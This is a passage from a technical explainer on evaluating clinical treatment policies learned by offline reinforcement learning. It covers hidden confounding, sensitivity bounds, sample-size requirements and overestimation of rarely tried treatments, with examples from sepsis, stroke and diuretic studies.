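For a single decision, a fair comparison requires that, among patients who look the same in the record, the doctors' choice was unrelated to how the patients would have fared. This is the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, call the version for a series of decisions *sequential ignorability*. Let $H_t$ be everything recorded up to decision $t$, $A_t$ the action taken, and $W_t$ what would happen to the patient afterwards under every possible course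 of treatment. Then

$$A_t \perp W_t \mid H_t \qquad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, T$$

where $\perp$ means "is unrelated to". Most methods of off-policy evaluation rely on this condition, often without stating it.

The condition has to hold at every decision. A doctor may base treatment on the recorded blood pressure at 08:00, but at noon withhold fluid because the patient looks short of breath, which the record doesn't show. If 5% of decisions, scattered at random, depend on something unrecorded that affects survival, about 60% of 18-step stays contain at least one such decision.

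The errors can also multiply. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has no effect at all. Half the patients have a hidden trait that makes them survive, and the other half die. At each decision, doctors treat 59% of the future survivors and 41% of the others. Importance sampling would give these survival rates, even with unlimited data:

| Number of decisions | Always treat | Never treat | True rate for both |
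|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% | 50% |
| 5 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 18 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 50% |

The doctors' slight preference barely matters for one decision, but patients whom they treated 18 times in a row almost all have the trait.

The error grows this fast because the trait is permanent. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* contrasts passing influences, such as a patient's momentary distress, with lasting ones, such as frailty and poverty. According to *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022), the important hidden variables in medicine are almost always highly persistent.

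### What doctors know and the data lack

Clinicians act on how a patient looks and what she tells them, and much of this is never recorded. Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so the database may omit a chronic illness. For example, an emergency physician told Namkoong and colleagues that undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and so delay antibiotics. If these patients die more often because of their heart failure, late antibiotics will look more dangerous than they are.

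Researchers can also leave out a confounder that the hospital did record. One published model of diabetes care describes patients by their long-term blood sugar but not their kidney function, although the treatment recommended in guidelines depends on kidney function. The AI Clinician's 750 patient groups may likewise combine patients whom a doctor would treat differently.

No calculation on the data can prove that the state contains every confounder, so Gottesman and colleagues (2018) recommend asking expert clinicians whether it contains the information they would need to make the decision.

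### A stroke policy that seemed to beat the doctors

Confounders can make a comparison unfair even when they are recorded. Rhee (2026) found this in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, using a Korean registry of 129,033 admissions for ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery deprives part of the brain of blood. Rhee, who works for the medical AI company JLK, based the main analysis on 44,894 patients admitted to 20 large hospitals after a guideline change in 2018.

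The task was to choose among six drug strategies, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. Five used antiplatelets or anticoagulants, which prevent clots, with or without a cholesterol-lowering statin, and the sixth used none of these drugs. The state had 421 features. The reward depended mainly on disability at three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Each point on that scale changed the reward by 0.167.

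Rhee first compared five algorithms using the same reward: behavioural cloning, conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, batch-constrained Q-learning, and the Decision Transformer, which treats a patient's history as a sequence to continue. None showed a clear gain over the doctors. Rhee then applied conservative Q-learning with several rewards to the patients admitted after the guideline change, and estimated the gain by fitted Q evaluation.

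| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 (0.0001 to 0.014) |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 (0.006 to 0.014) |
| Three-month outcome, severity removed | +0.0033 (−0.001 to 0.008) |
| Outcome and early worsening, severity removed from both | +0.0025 (−0.002 to 0.007) |
| One-year outcome (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 (0.006 to 0.020) |
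| One-year outcome, severity removed | −0.0004 (−0.005 to 0.004) |

The gain of 0.0101 amounts to only 0.06 points on the Rankin scale, far too little for a patient to notice. A hospital might still take its p-value of 0.0002 as strong evidence for the policy.

To remove the effect of severity, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from 743 pre-treatment features, and based the reward only on the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. A patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends at 3 now counts as a success, while one with a predicted score of 1 who ends at 2 counts as a failure. The model explained 70% of the variation in three-month outcomes.

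The one-year results are the most convincing, because their intervals do not overlap and the two rewards differ only in the subtraction. At three months, the intervals overlap, and the corrected reward also drops an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery. With the early-worsening penalty, removing severity from the final outcome alone turned the gain into a loss of 0.0065.

In theory, subtracting a prediction made before treatment changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the gap between two given policies should stay the same. The gap vanished, which suggests that fitted Q evaluation had not fully adjusted for severity, although training a new policy on each reward may explain part of the change.

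The correction could also have removed some real benefit. When Rhee added known treatment effects to synthetic outcomes, the method removed about a quarter of their size. Allowing for that loss raises the gain from 0.0033 to only 0.0045, or 0.03 Rankin points.

Rhee turned the experience into a checklist of six steps:

| Check | Result in the stroke data |
|---|---|
| Confirm the gain with fitted Q evaluation | The algorithms' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times larger |
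| Check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients | 0.21%, or about 94 patients |
| Calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be | The gain of 0.0101 passed easily |
| Remove predicted severity from the reward | No clear gain remained |
| Try methods from outside reinforcement learning | The apparent benefit of statins fell by 75%, and no treatment clearly reduced repeat ischaemic strokes |
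| See whether subgroup findings survive the correction | A difference by stroke severity remained, but one between hospitals disappeared |

Rhee applied the checklist to three prominent studies, including the AI Clinician, and found that none reported fitted Q evaluation or removed severity from the reward. Nobody has yet validated the checklist on other data. Its first step, fitted Q evaluation, is not enough on its own, since it greatly overestimated the value of the insulin policies that Frost and colleagues learned from windowed data.

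The registry is a limited test of sequential learning. 98.3% of the state features barely changed between the two decisions, so the problem was close to a single decision. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots) already received the recommended anticoagulants, which left little room for improvement.

### Why confounding made the policy look good

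In the two-by-two example, confounding makes a good drug look bad, and it would also make a learned policy of withholding that drug look good. An algorithm that used only the totals would never give the drug and would predict 18% mortality. Under the doctors' treatment decisions, 25.8% of the patients died, so the policy would appear to save nearly 8 lives per 100 patients. But withholding the drug from everyone would actually raise mortality to 30%.

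In general, the policy gets undeserved credit for avoiding a drug that confounding makes look too harmful, or for prescribing one that confounding makes look too helpful.

Rhee attributes the reversal to the reward, which reflects how ill patients were at the start as well as how much the treatment helped. But deaths in the textbook case reflect severity just as much, so the direction of the bias must also depend on which patients receive each treatment. The registry has examples of both directions. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, those on anticoagulants had previously had more severe strokes, and they appeared to have more repeat strokes.

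Statins show the opposite pattern. Doctors prescribed them to 92% of men under 65, who had relatively mild strokes, and to 87.5% of women aged 75 or over, whose strokes were the most severe on average. Statins appeared to improve the outcome by 0.21 Rankin points before the correction and by 0.05 afterwards. In another uncorrected analysis in the same paper, the benefit was only 0.006 points, so its size is very uncertain. Statins were involved in 57% of the learned policy's disagreements with the doctors. A policy that prescribed them more often would look better than it is, because the patients who receive statins more often tend to have milder strokes.

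### How much hidden confounding would change the answer

The third step of the checklist uses the *E-value*, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, high enough to seem very secure, but Rhee points out that the E-value does not test for severity that is already part of the reward. The calculation is also doubtful. Rhee based it on the gain divided by its standard error, so a tiny gain can get a huge E-value if the estimate is precise. Under a different assumption about the standard error, the value rises to 302.

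A sensitivity analysis for confounding is more informative if it limits the influence of hidden factors and reports every result possible within that limit. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* uses the *marginal sensitivity model*. Let $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ be the recorded probability that doctors choose action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi_b(a \mid s,u)$ the probability once the hidden information $u$ is included. The researcher chooses a number $\Lambda$ (lambda) and assumes that

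$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a \mid s,u)\big)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a \mid s)\big)} \;\le\; \Lambda$$

The fraction compares the odds of treatment with and without the hidden information. If $\Lambda$ is 1, hidden factors do not affect treatment. If $\Lambda$ is 1.5 and doctors treat half the patients in a state, each patient's chance of treatment lies between 40% and 60%.

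Patients whom doctors were especially likely to treat are over-represented among the treated and should count for less. The limit on the odds implies a limit on this correction:

$$\pi_b(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\pi_b(a \mid s)}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s,u)} \;\le\; \pi_b(a \mid s) + \Lambda\big(1-\pi_b(a \mid s)\big)$$

With $\Lambda$ at 1.5, each patient's weight can range from 0.83 to 1.25. In the earlier example, 1,000 treated patients have 20% mortality and 1,000 untreated patients have 30%. The highest possible mortality comes from giving the patients who died the largest weight, and the lowest from giving them the smallest.

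| $\Lambda$ | Possible mortality with the drug | Possible mortality without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 16.7–25.0% | 25.0–37.5% |
| 2 | 15.0–30.0% | 22.5–45.0% |

At 1.5 the two ranges meet, and above that the data no longer show whether the drug helps.

The right value of $\Lambda$ can't be determined from the data, but the recorded variables give a sense of its scale. The same paper reports how much the odds of treatment changed when each variable in its MIMIC-III sepsis data was left out in turn. The 90th percentile of these changes corresponded to a $\Lambda$ of 1.42 and the 99th to 2.48. A hidden factor as influential as the strongest recorded variables could therefore overturn the 10-point benefit in the example.

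An algorithm can also plan for the worst case by assuming, at each step, the least favourable transition probabilities that $\Lambda$ allows. With sepsis data, raising $\Lambda$ shifted this method's recommendations from fluid alone towards vasopressors. The authors do not offer this as medical advice, and ARISE FLUIDS found no average advantage for early vasopressors. In one of their simulations, an ordinary algorithm's policy scored −2.34, while always choosing the moderate treatment would have scored 0. Worst-case planning with $\Lambda$ at 3 improved the score to −1.86, closing only about a fifth of the gap.

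Over a series of decisions, the ranges can become too wide to use. If doctors treat half the patients at each of 18 decisions and $\Lambda$ is 1.5, the correction for a patient they treated every time could range from 0.04 to 55. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* reports that existing methods give extremely conservative bounds when hidden factors persist.

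Hidden confounding in even one decision can make a comparison of treatment policies unreliable. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis patients over five decisions and let a hidden factor affect only the first, whether to give antibiotics. They assumed this factor could change the odds of receiving antibiotics by at most a factor of 2. Under that assumption, a simple bound was too wide to show that starting antibiotics immediately was better, as it was in the simulator. A tighter method ranked the policies correctly. In data with stronger confounding, the tighter method could still distinguish the policies up to an odds ratio of 5.6, compared with 1.75 for the simple bound.

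A similar problem arises when the effects of rarely tried treatments are unknown and can only be given as ranges. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, found that only 6.6% of the policy comparisons involving such treatments on the ICU-Sepsis benchmark had a definite winner without further assumptions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting an evaluation with a wide range until researchers collect data on the missing factor.

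### Decisions for which the assumption is reasonable

ICU databases contain the vital signs and blood results that influence doctors most, so a hidden factor may well matter less than the recorded ones. This argument is strongest when staff respond to a number in the record. In the data that Frost and colleagues analysed, nurses usually raised insulin within minutes of a high glucose reading. The argument also holds well when staff adjust a running vasopressor to keep blood pressure near a target, provided the state contains the reading they acted on. Namkoong and colleagues likewise assume that, after the first antibiotic decision, a trained team follows protocols based on recorded measurements. The argument is much weaker for that first decision, or for withholding treatment from a patient who seems to be dying.

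Researchers can partly check for lasting hidden factors, because these often affect earlier measurements in a patient's history. In the MIMIC-III sepsis data, adding the two previous states improved predictions of the next state, but adding a third and fourth made no detectable difference. Including those two states can therefore capture some of what the current measurements miss. The check cannot detect a factor that affects only the current decision and its result.

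*Natural experiments* use variation in treatment that has nothing to do with the patient's prognosis. Sjoding and colleagues suggest using differences in doctors' habits. If two doctors with different habits take alternate shifts, which one a patient gets is close to random. Differences between hospitals are riskier to use. Rhee tried to use each hospital's rate of anticoagulant prescription, but 10 of 28 patient characteristics varied with the rate. Comparing hospitals before and after they adopted a new treatment also failed, because their outcomes were not following parallel trends beforehand.

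Researchers can also compare two treatments that doctors give for the same reason. After the initial fluid dose in sepsis, the guideline allows doctors to give further fluid either generously or sparingly, so the choice may depend more on a unit's custom than on how ill the patient is. Comparing these approaches in similar patients is much fairer than comparing septic shock patients who received a vasopressor with those who did not. The patients who did not receive one may mostly be those who were already recovering or whom doctors no longer expected to save.

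## How many records each treatment needs

Even with correct action labels and fair comparisons, an estimate can be badly wrong if too few patients received the treatment. The sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues used look plentiful, with 19,275 patients and about 13 decisions each, or roughly 250,000 rows. But an algorithm needs a separate value for every action in every state, and one of their models had 750 states and 25 actions. The average state-action pair therefore has about 13 records:

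$$\frac{19{,}275 \times 13}{750 \times 25} \approx 13$$

Many pairs have fewer, because doctors use some treatments much more than others. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) used a similar set of 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III. The most common action, the lowest band of both fluid and vasopressor, made up 27.1% of the records, and the rarest made up 1.9%. If 250,000 rows were split in these proportions, the average state would have about 90 records of the most common action and 6 of the rarest. The split is probably more uneven within individual states, since doctors seldom give a large vasopressor dose to a patient with normal blood pressure.

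A larger database can still have fewer records of its rarest treatment. The same paper analyses 1.3 million clinic visits by people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore, where doctors chose among 13 options. They left the treatment unchanged at 64.0% of visits and chose the rarest option at 0.01%. That option has only about 130 records, which must then be divided among states.

### The precision of one death rate

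Take a single decision, and suppose that 21% of patients die, as in the data of Gottesman and colleagues. If $n$ patients in the same state received the same action and a share $p$ of them died, the 95% confidence interval for mortality is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 20 records, the estimated mortality is 21% plus or minus 18 percentage points. This approximation is rough for so few patients, but even by an exact calculation, four deaths among 20 patients are compatible with a true mortality of 6% to 44%.

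To find how many records give a chosen margin $w$, rearrange the formula:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

A margin of 2 points takes about 1,600 records. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

Comparing two treatments takes more data than measuring one, because both death rates are uncertain. The *power* of a comparison is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each action needs

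$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two death rates. If one treatment has 21% mortality, the number depends on how much better the other is:

| Mortality with the better treatment | Records needed for each action |
|---|---|
| 11% | 210 |
| 16% | 940 |
| 18% | 2,730 |
| 19% | 6,280 |
| 20% | 25,600 |

A drop in mortality from 21% to 18% would save one patient in 33, which is a clinically important gain. Detecting it takes 2,730 records for each of the 18,750 pairs. That comes to 51 million rows, or about 3.9 million patients, even if doctors spread their choices evenly. Gottesman and colleagues had one two-hundredth of that number of patients.

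Extra records of the usual treatment do little to make up for having too few of the unusual one. Even if the usual treatment's 21% death rate were known exactly, the unusual treatment, with a death rate of 18%, would still need about 1,290 records.

These formulas assume correct labels, fair comparisons and independent patients. In the earlier example, where 30% of treatments were missing from the record at random, the measured effect was only 77% of the true effect. A 3-point benefit would then look like 2.3 points. Detecting it would take about 4,600 records per action, and the extra records would not remove confounding.

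Rows from the same patient are not independent. A patient who stays in the same state on the same dose for five windows contributes five rows but only one outcome, survival or death, so 20 rows might come from as few as four patients.

### What a minimum count guarantees

Researchers usually deal with rare state-action pairs by setting a minimum count. The *ICU-Sepsis* benchmark accepts a pair only if it appears more than 20 times in the records. Alif and colleagues counted 2,238 accepted pairs out of 17,825 (13%) in the released version, or about three actions per state. For every other pair, the benchmark substitutes the average result of the accepted actions in that state.

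The AI Clinician's paper describes its threshold as excluding transitions seen fewer than five times, whereas *ICU-Sepsis* treats it as a minimum of five records for each state-action pair. The first rule would be much stricter, because a pair could have 20 records spread across 15 next states, with no transition seen five times.

A replication suggests that the rule applied to state-action pairs. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the system from its public code and examined a state with 632 records. Doctors had chosen the most common action there 161 times and the system's recommended action only 6 times. Under the stricter rule, the recommended action would have been kept only if at least five of those six patients had moved to the same next state.

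Komorowski and colleagues defended their system by pointing out that doctors had chosen its recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. But their training data averaged only about 255 rows per state, so 5% is about 13 rows. In the remaining 237 states, the share was 5% or less.

They also tested the estimated transition probabilities by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' own policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This is good evidence that the model reproduces ordinary care, but it hardly tests the rare state-action pairs. If the estimated mortality for the action with 6 records out of 632 were wrong by 20 percentage points, the average for that state would change by only about 0.2 percentage points.

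A treatment with only a few records can easily show no deaths by luck. If its true mortality is 21%, the chance that every recorded patient survived is $0.79^n$. That is 31% with five records, 24% with six and 0.7% with 21.

An experiment in *ICU-Sepsis* shows how much the threshold can matter. The team built two versions of the benchmark from the same data and computed the best policy in each:

| | Threshold of 5 | Threshold of 20 | Patients in the data |
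|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 96% | 88% | 77% |
| Average number of steps | 24.8 | 11.0 | 13.3 |

The team suspects that, with the lower threshold, the policy exploited rare actions that had turned out well by chance. To check, they removed allowed actions at random and measured survival again. Survival varied more with the threshold of 5, as expected if the policy relied on a few state-action pairs that had good outcomes by chance. Chance may also explain part of the remaining gap between 88% and 77%, and the team warns against drawing medical conclusions from the benchmark.

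A pair that only just passes the higher threshold has 21 records, so its death rate is uncertain by about 17 points. For a guarantee that holds whatever the true death rate, statisticians use Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the error in a death rate from $n$ independent patients is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

For 21 records and 95% confidence, this limit is 30 points. If the limit has to hold for all 2,238 accepted pairs at once, it grows to 52 points for pairs with 21 records. Pairs with more records have tighter limits, but meeting the threshold alone does not guarantee a tighter limit than these.

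The number of records needed also increases with the number of comparisons. Comparing the most common action in each of the benchmark's 713 states with the other accepted actions takes 1,525 comparisons. If all the treatments were equally good, about 76 of these would be statistically significant by chance, and roughly half of those would favour the less common treatment. With a standard correction for this many tests, detecting a 3-point gap requires about 8,700 records per action instead of 2,730.

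Alif and colleagues measured the effect of estimation error in simulators where they knew the right answers. They used a test that ranks one policy above another only if the ranking holds despite uncertainty about the rare actions. With exact transition probabilities for the accepted pairs, none of the 152,237 comparisons that passed the test on a sepsis simulator was wrong. When they estimated those probabilities from simulated records, about one in ten of the comparisons that passed was wrong, mostly because of estimation errors and the grouping of patients into states.

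Raising the threshold makes the estimates more reliable but excludes more of the actions doctors take. On the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, 48% of simulated stays under the doctors' policy include at least one action that the threshold excludes. Some of these actions may be mistakes, but others may be good treatments for unusual patients.

### From one decision to a series

The single-decision formulas can overstate the number of records needed, because an algorithm can judge a treatment by the states it leads to rather than directly by who lived and who died. The Bellman equation uses the values of those next states, which the algorithm estimates from every patient who passed through them. If the next states' survival chances are known and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 20 records give the treatment's average survival chance to within about 4 points instead of 18.

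In practice the algorithm has to estimate the values of the next states too, and their errors carry back to earlier decisions. How much this matters depends on whether the records cover the states and actions that the new policy would use. *Concentrability* measures this coverage. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of all decisions that would fall on a pair if doctors followed the target policy $\pi$, and let $d^{b}(s,a)$ be its share in the records. Then

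$$C = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{b}(s,a)}$$

$C$ is 1 if the policy would produce the same mix of decisions as the doctors. In the state that Ji and colleagues examined, a policy that always chose the recommended action would use it about 105 times (632/6) as often as the doctors did. If the policy's earlier choices also brought twice as many patients into that state, the ratio would be about 210. If the policy would use an action that no doctor ever chose, $C$ is infinite.

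The known bounds for *tabular* learning, in which an algorithm keeps a separate entry for every pair, use this number. To find a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, a good algorithm needs about

$$N \approx \frac{S\,C\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rows. Here $S$ is the number of states, $C$ is the concentrability of the best policy, and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. The formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and leaves out constants and logarithms. In the hardest problems of a given size, no algorithm can do much better. To do this well, an algorithm also has to treat high estimates for rare pairs with suspicion.

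The formula doesn't include the number of actions because $C$ already reflects it. If doctors divided their choices equally among 25 actions, a policy that always picked one action would have a $C$ of 25, provided patients reached each state as often under that policy as under the doctors' choices.

With rewards of up to 1 at every step, the highest possible value is $H$. If the allowed error is a fraction $\delta$ of that maximum, then $\varepsilon = \delta H$ and the formula becomes

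$$N \approx \frac{S\,C\,H}{\delta^2}$$

For a problem the size of the sepsis model, with 750 states, 13 steps and an allowed error of 2%, the formula gives a requirement of about 49 million rows, or 3.75 million patients, if $C$ is 2. That value of $C$ would mean that the best policy is very close to what doctors already do. If $C$ is 105, the requirement rises to 2.6 billion rows. These are order-of-magnitude estimates for the worst case, and real care may need far fewer rows, for instance if most treatments in most states lead to similar results. But the shortfall still matters, because even the lower estimate is about 200 times the 250,000 rows available.

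This bound helps only if $C$ is finite and reasonably small. Without any assumption about coverage, the requirement can grow exponentially. Data are *passively collected* if nobody could use early results to decide what to try next, which is true of all hospital records. For $A$ actions and stays of $H$ decisions, the number of patients needed in the worst case is then at least on the order of

$$\frac{A^{\min(H,\,S-1)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

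This holds even for the best behaviour policy that anyone could have chosen without knowing the disease.

An invented disease shows where the exponent comes from. A patient recovers only if she gets the right treatment at each of 13 decisions. If doctors choose at random between two treatments, one patient in $2^{13}$, or 8,192, gets the right sequence, so a database of 19,275 patients would contain about two such patients. With 25 treatments, the chance is about 1 in $10^{18}$. An online learner that could observe whether every treatment so far had been right would need far fewer patients, because once it had found the right first treatment, it could keep using it and experiment only with the second.

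The two bounds agree because $C$ is 8,192 in the two-treatment example. The first applies when there is good reason to think that the records cover the policy of interest, and the second applies otherwise.

Sepsis care probably lies somewhere in between. Doctors don't choose treatments at random, and a patient who gets a poor treatment can often still recover. Different courses of treatment can therefore lead to the same state, which lets an algorithm combine the first half of one patient's stay with the second half of another's. However, $C$ can't be read directly from the records, because working out how often a new policy would reach each state requires transition probabilities that the records may be too sparse to estimate.

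### One yes-or-no choice a day

The most direct way to need fewer records is to ask a simpler question. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid through the urine, using 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine by emergency patients who needed extra oxygen. The only decision was whether to give a loop diuretic each day, for up to eight days, and the team grouped patients into 60 states.

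The 29,765 stays used for training produced 226,178 daily windows, an average of about 3,770 per state and 1,885 per state-action pair. The average per pair is roughly 140 times that in the sepsis model. The windows were spread fairly evenly across states, with a standard deviation of about 1,190 per state.

The resulting policy left the decision to doctors in 36 states, where the team judged that the choice made little difference. In 22 others it recommended what most doctors already did. It differed from the majority in only the last two, where it always recommended the diuretic and doctors gave it about 35% of the time. Patients in those two states were slightly older and had signs of both excess fluid and mild kidney impairment. The team suggests that the kidney problems made doctors hesitate.

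The team then tested the policy on 6,805 stays from the following year. Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, but the 95% interval for the reduction ran from just below zero to 1.05 percentage points. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through either of the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, and the interval for the reduction was 0.4 to 2.8 points.

Even those 2,152 stays had an effective sample size of only about 550 patients after reweighting, whereas by the formula above, detecting a drop from 3.8% to 2.2% with 80% power takes about 1,780 per group. The result may also reflect unrecorded differences between patients, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

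The simplifications that allow this precision also make the recommendation much less useful. The policy doesn't specify a dose and counts a small tablet and a large injection as the same action. It makes one decision a day, at 6 a.m., which suits ward rounds but would be useless for a sepsis patient whose blood pressure can collapse within an hour. Lee and colleagues write that a policy fit for hospital use would need finer choices and additional data.

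### Sharing records between doses and patients

Other methods keep the detailed question and let each record inform more than one estimate. This table compares the average number of records under several designs, using the 250,000 sepsis rows for all but the last:

| Design | Records per estimate |
|---|---|
| 750 states, 25 dose combinations | 13 |
| 750 states, 5 fluid bands and 5 vasopressor bands valued separately | 67 |
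| 750 states, yes or no for each drug | 84 |
| 100 states, 25 dose combinations | 100 |
| Diuretic study: 60 states, yes or no | 1,885 |

The second design uses *factored* doses. It assumes that the value of a combination is the sum of one part for the fluid and one for the vasopressor:

$$Q(s, \text{fluid}, \text{vasopressor}) = Q_1(s, \text{fluid}) + Q_2(s, \text{vasopressor})$$

Data from every patient who received the third fluid band now help to estimate its effect, whatever their vasopressor dose. The number of unknown values per state falls from 25 to nine, which is five for each drug minus one because both share the value of giving neither.

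Using fewer records in this way is valid only if the two drugs act independently. Suppose that, compared with giving neither, fluid alone raises survival by 4 points and a vasopressor alone lowers it by 2, because it tightens blood vessels that have too little blood in them. Adding the two effects predicts that the combination raises survival by 2 points. If fluid makes the vasopressor work properly, the true gain might be 10. The formula also gives a value to combinations that no doctor has used, which is useful if the drugs do act independently but dangerous if the combination is toxic.

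Coarser states need fewer records because they treat more patients as alike, but they risk merging patients who need different treatment. They also make the result depend on where the boundaries between states fall. In the earlier clustering experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, agreement between recommended treatments was only 26% when the clustering was rerun, even though the average state-treatment pair had about 100 records.

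*ICU-Sepsis* built 30 versions of the benchmark with different clusterings and found no significant differences in their overall properties. This is compatible with the previous finding, although the two seem to conflict. If several treatments in a state have nearly the same estimated value, a small change in the clustering can change which one ranks highest while barely changing the policy's overall value.

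Some of the disagreement may therefore be harmless. Counting only exact matches also treats two neighbouring dose bands as a disagreement, just like two opposite treatments. Still, rerunning the same program on the same data would usually give a doctor a different dose, so the records don't determine the answer.

To account for this instability, Lee and colleagues tried many state definitions on ten random divisions of the training data and chose the settings that performed well across them. When they used only one definition and one division, estimated mortality under the worst resulting policy was 7.5%, compared with 6.2% under the doctors' decisions and 5.7% under the full method.

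*Function approximation* drops the groups and uses a formula or a neural network to predict value from the patient's measurements. A linear formula with 47 measurements needs 48 coefficients per action, or 1,200 for 25 actions, instead of 18,750 separate values. Records from patients with a pressure of 58 then also affect the estimates for patients with a pressure of 60.

The drawback is that the formula must have the right shape. If both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous, a formula that is linear in pressure will misjudge one or the other. A neural network can fit both, but it will also produce a value for a pair with no records, without showing the user that the count is zero.

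Theorists have proved that even if a linear formula can represent the true values exactly and the records cover the measurements well, estimating a policy's value can take a number of records that grows exponentially with the horizon. A stronger assumption avoids this exponential growth, namely that applying one step of the Bellman equation to any formula of the chosen form gives another formula of the same form. That assumption is very hard to verify for sepsis.

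Copying the rare records adds no information. Nambiar and colleagues resampled their training data so that every action appeared equally often, which made their algorithm more likely to recommend unusual treatments. In the diabetes data, this raised the share of the rarest option 776-fold, so roughly 80 real visits became about 60,000 rows. Using the number of rows instead of the number of visits in the formulas above would make the interval 28 times too narrow.

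How much information new patients add depends on how their doctors treat them. Ji and colleagues found one action 6 times in 632 records of a state. If doctors at other hospitals chose that action at the same rate, collecting 1,290 records of it would take about 136,000 records of the state. If they chose it 20% of the time, 6,450 would be enough, provided that their patients and charting were similar.

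## What algorithms do with treatments that were rarely tried

A learning algorithm recommends the treatment with the highest estimated value. If some estimates come from hundreds of patients and others from six, the highest is often one of the unreliable ones, and it is usually too high.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose that in one severe state, doctors gave the usual treatment to 500 patients, of whom 20% died. They also tried eight unusual treatments on six patients each. All eight are worse, each with a true mortality of 30%. An unusual treatment will look better than the usual one if at most one of its six patients died, which has a 42% chance. The chance that at least one of the eight looks better is 99%.

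| Records of each unusual treatment | Chance that at least one looks better than the usual treatment |
|---|---|
| 6 | 99% |
| 21 | 83% |
| 200 | under 1% |

When each of the eight treatments has six records, the algorithm predicts 6% mortality on average for the treatment it picks, but the true mortality is 30%. The prediction is too low because the algorithm picks the treatment with the lowest estimate, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

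*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves a minimum for this error. Suppose that $m$ actions are equally good, that the errors in their estimates add up to zero, and that the average squared error is $C$. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

With 25 actions, 20 records of each and 21% mortality, the typical error is 9 percentage points, so the minimum excess is about 2 points. The usual excess is about 18 points if the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. *ADDQ* (2025) derives a similar minimum for a simple decision problem. That minimum grows with the number of actions and halves when the number of patients quadruples. It roughly triples when the number of actions rises from 5 to 25 and the number of patients stays the same.

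Double Q-learning, a common countermeasure, keeps two sets of estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to score it. In the example, the second set would estimate the chosen treatment's mortality at about 30% on average, which is accurate, but the first set would still choose the wrong treatment. In the usual neural-network version, the second set is an older copy of the first and shares many of its errors, which may be why *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as only partial.

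### How the error moves backwards

Through the Bellman equation, an error in one state also affects earlier decisions. Suppose that all six patients who received one of the unusual treatments in the severe state survived. In an earlier state, doctors choose between treatments X and Y, each of which thousands of patients have received. After X, 10% of patients die and 90% reach the severe state. After Y, all patients reach a stable state from which 78% survive.

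| | Treatment X | Treatment Y |
|---|---|---|
| Survival if doctors later give the usual treatment | 0.9 × 80% = 72% | 78% |
| Algorithm's estimate | 0.9 × 100% = 90% | 78% |
| Survival if doctors follow the algorithm | 0.9 × 70% = 63% | 78% |

The algorithm recommends X, although Y is better and both have plenty of records. Someone who checked the number of records in the earlier state would find nothing wrong. The next update passes the 90% to every state that leads to this one.

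Underestimates spread much less. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) explains that the algorithm is less likely to choose an action that looks worse than it is, so the action's value is less likely to enter the calculation for earlier states.

The accumulated error can be large. Gottesman and colleagues estimated the value of a learned sepsis policy with the same kind of transition model used to learn it. On their scale, the doctors' practice was worth about 30, and a value of 50 would mean that no patient died. The learned policy's estimated value was about 70, which would require eliminating all deaths and roughly halving patients' time in the ICU.

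### Treatments with no records at all

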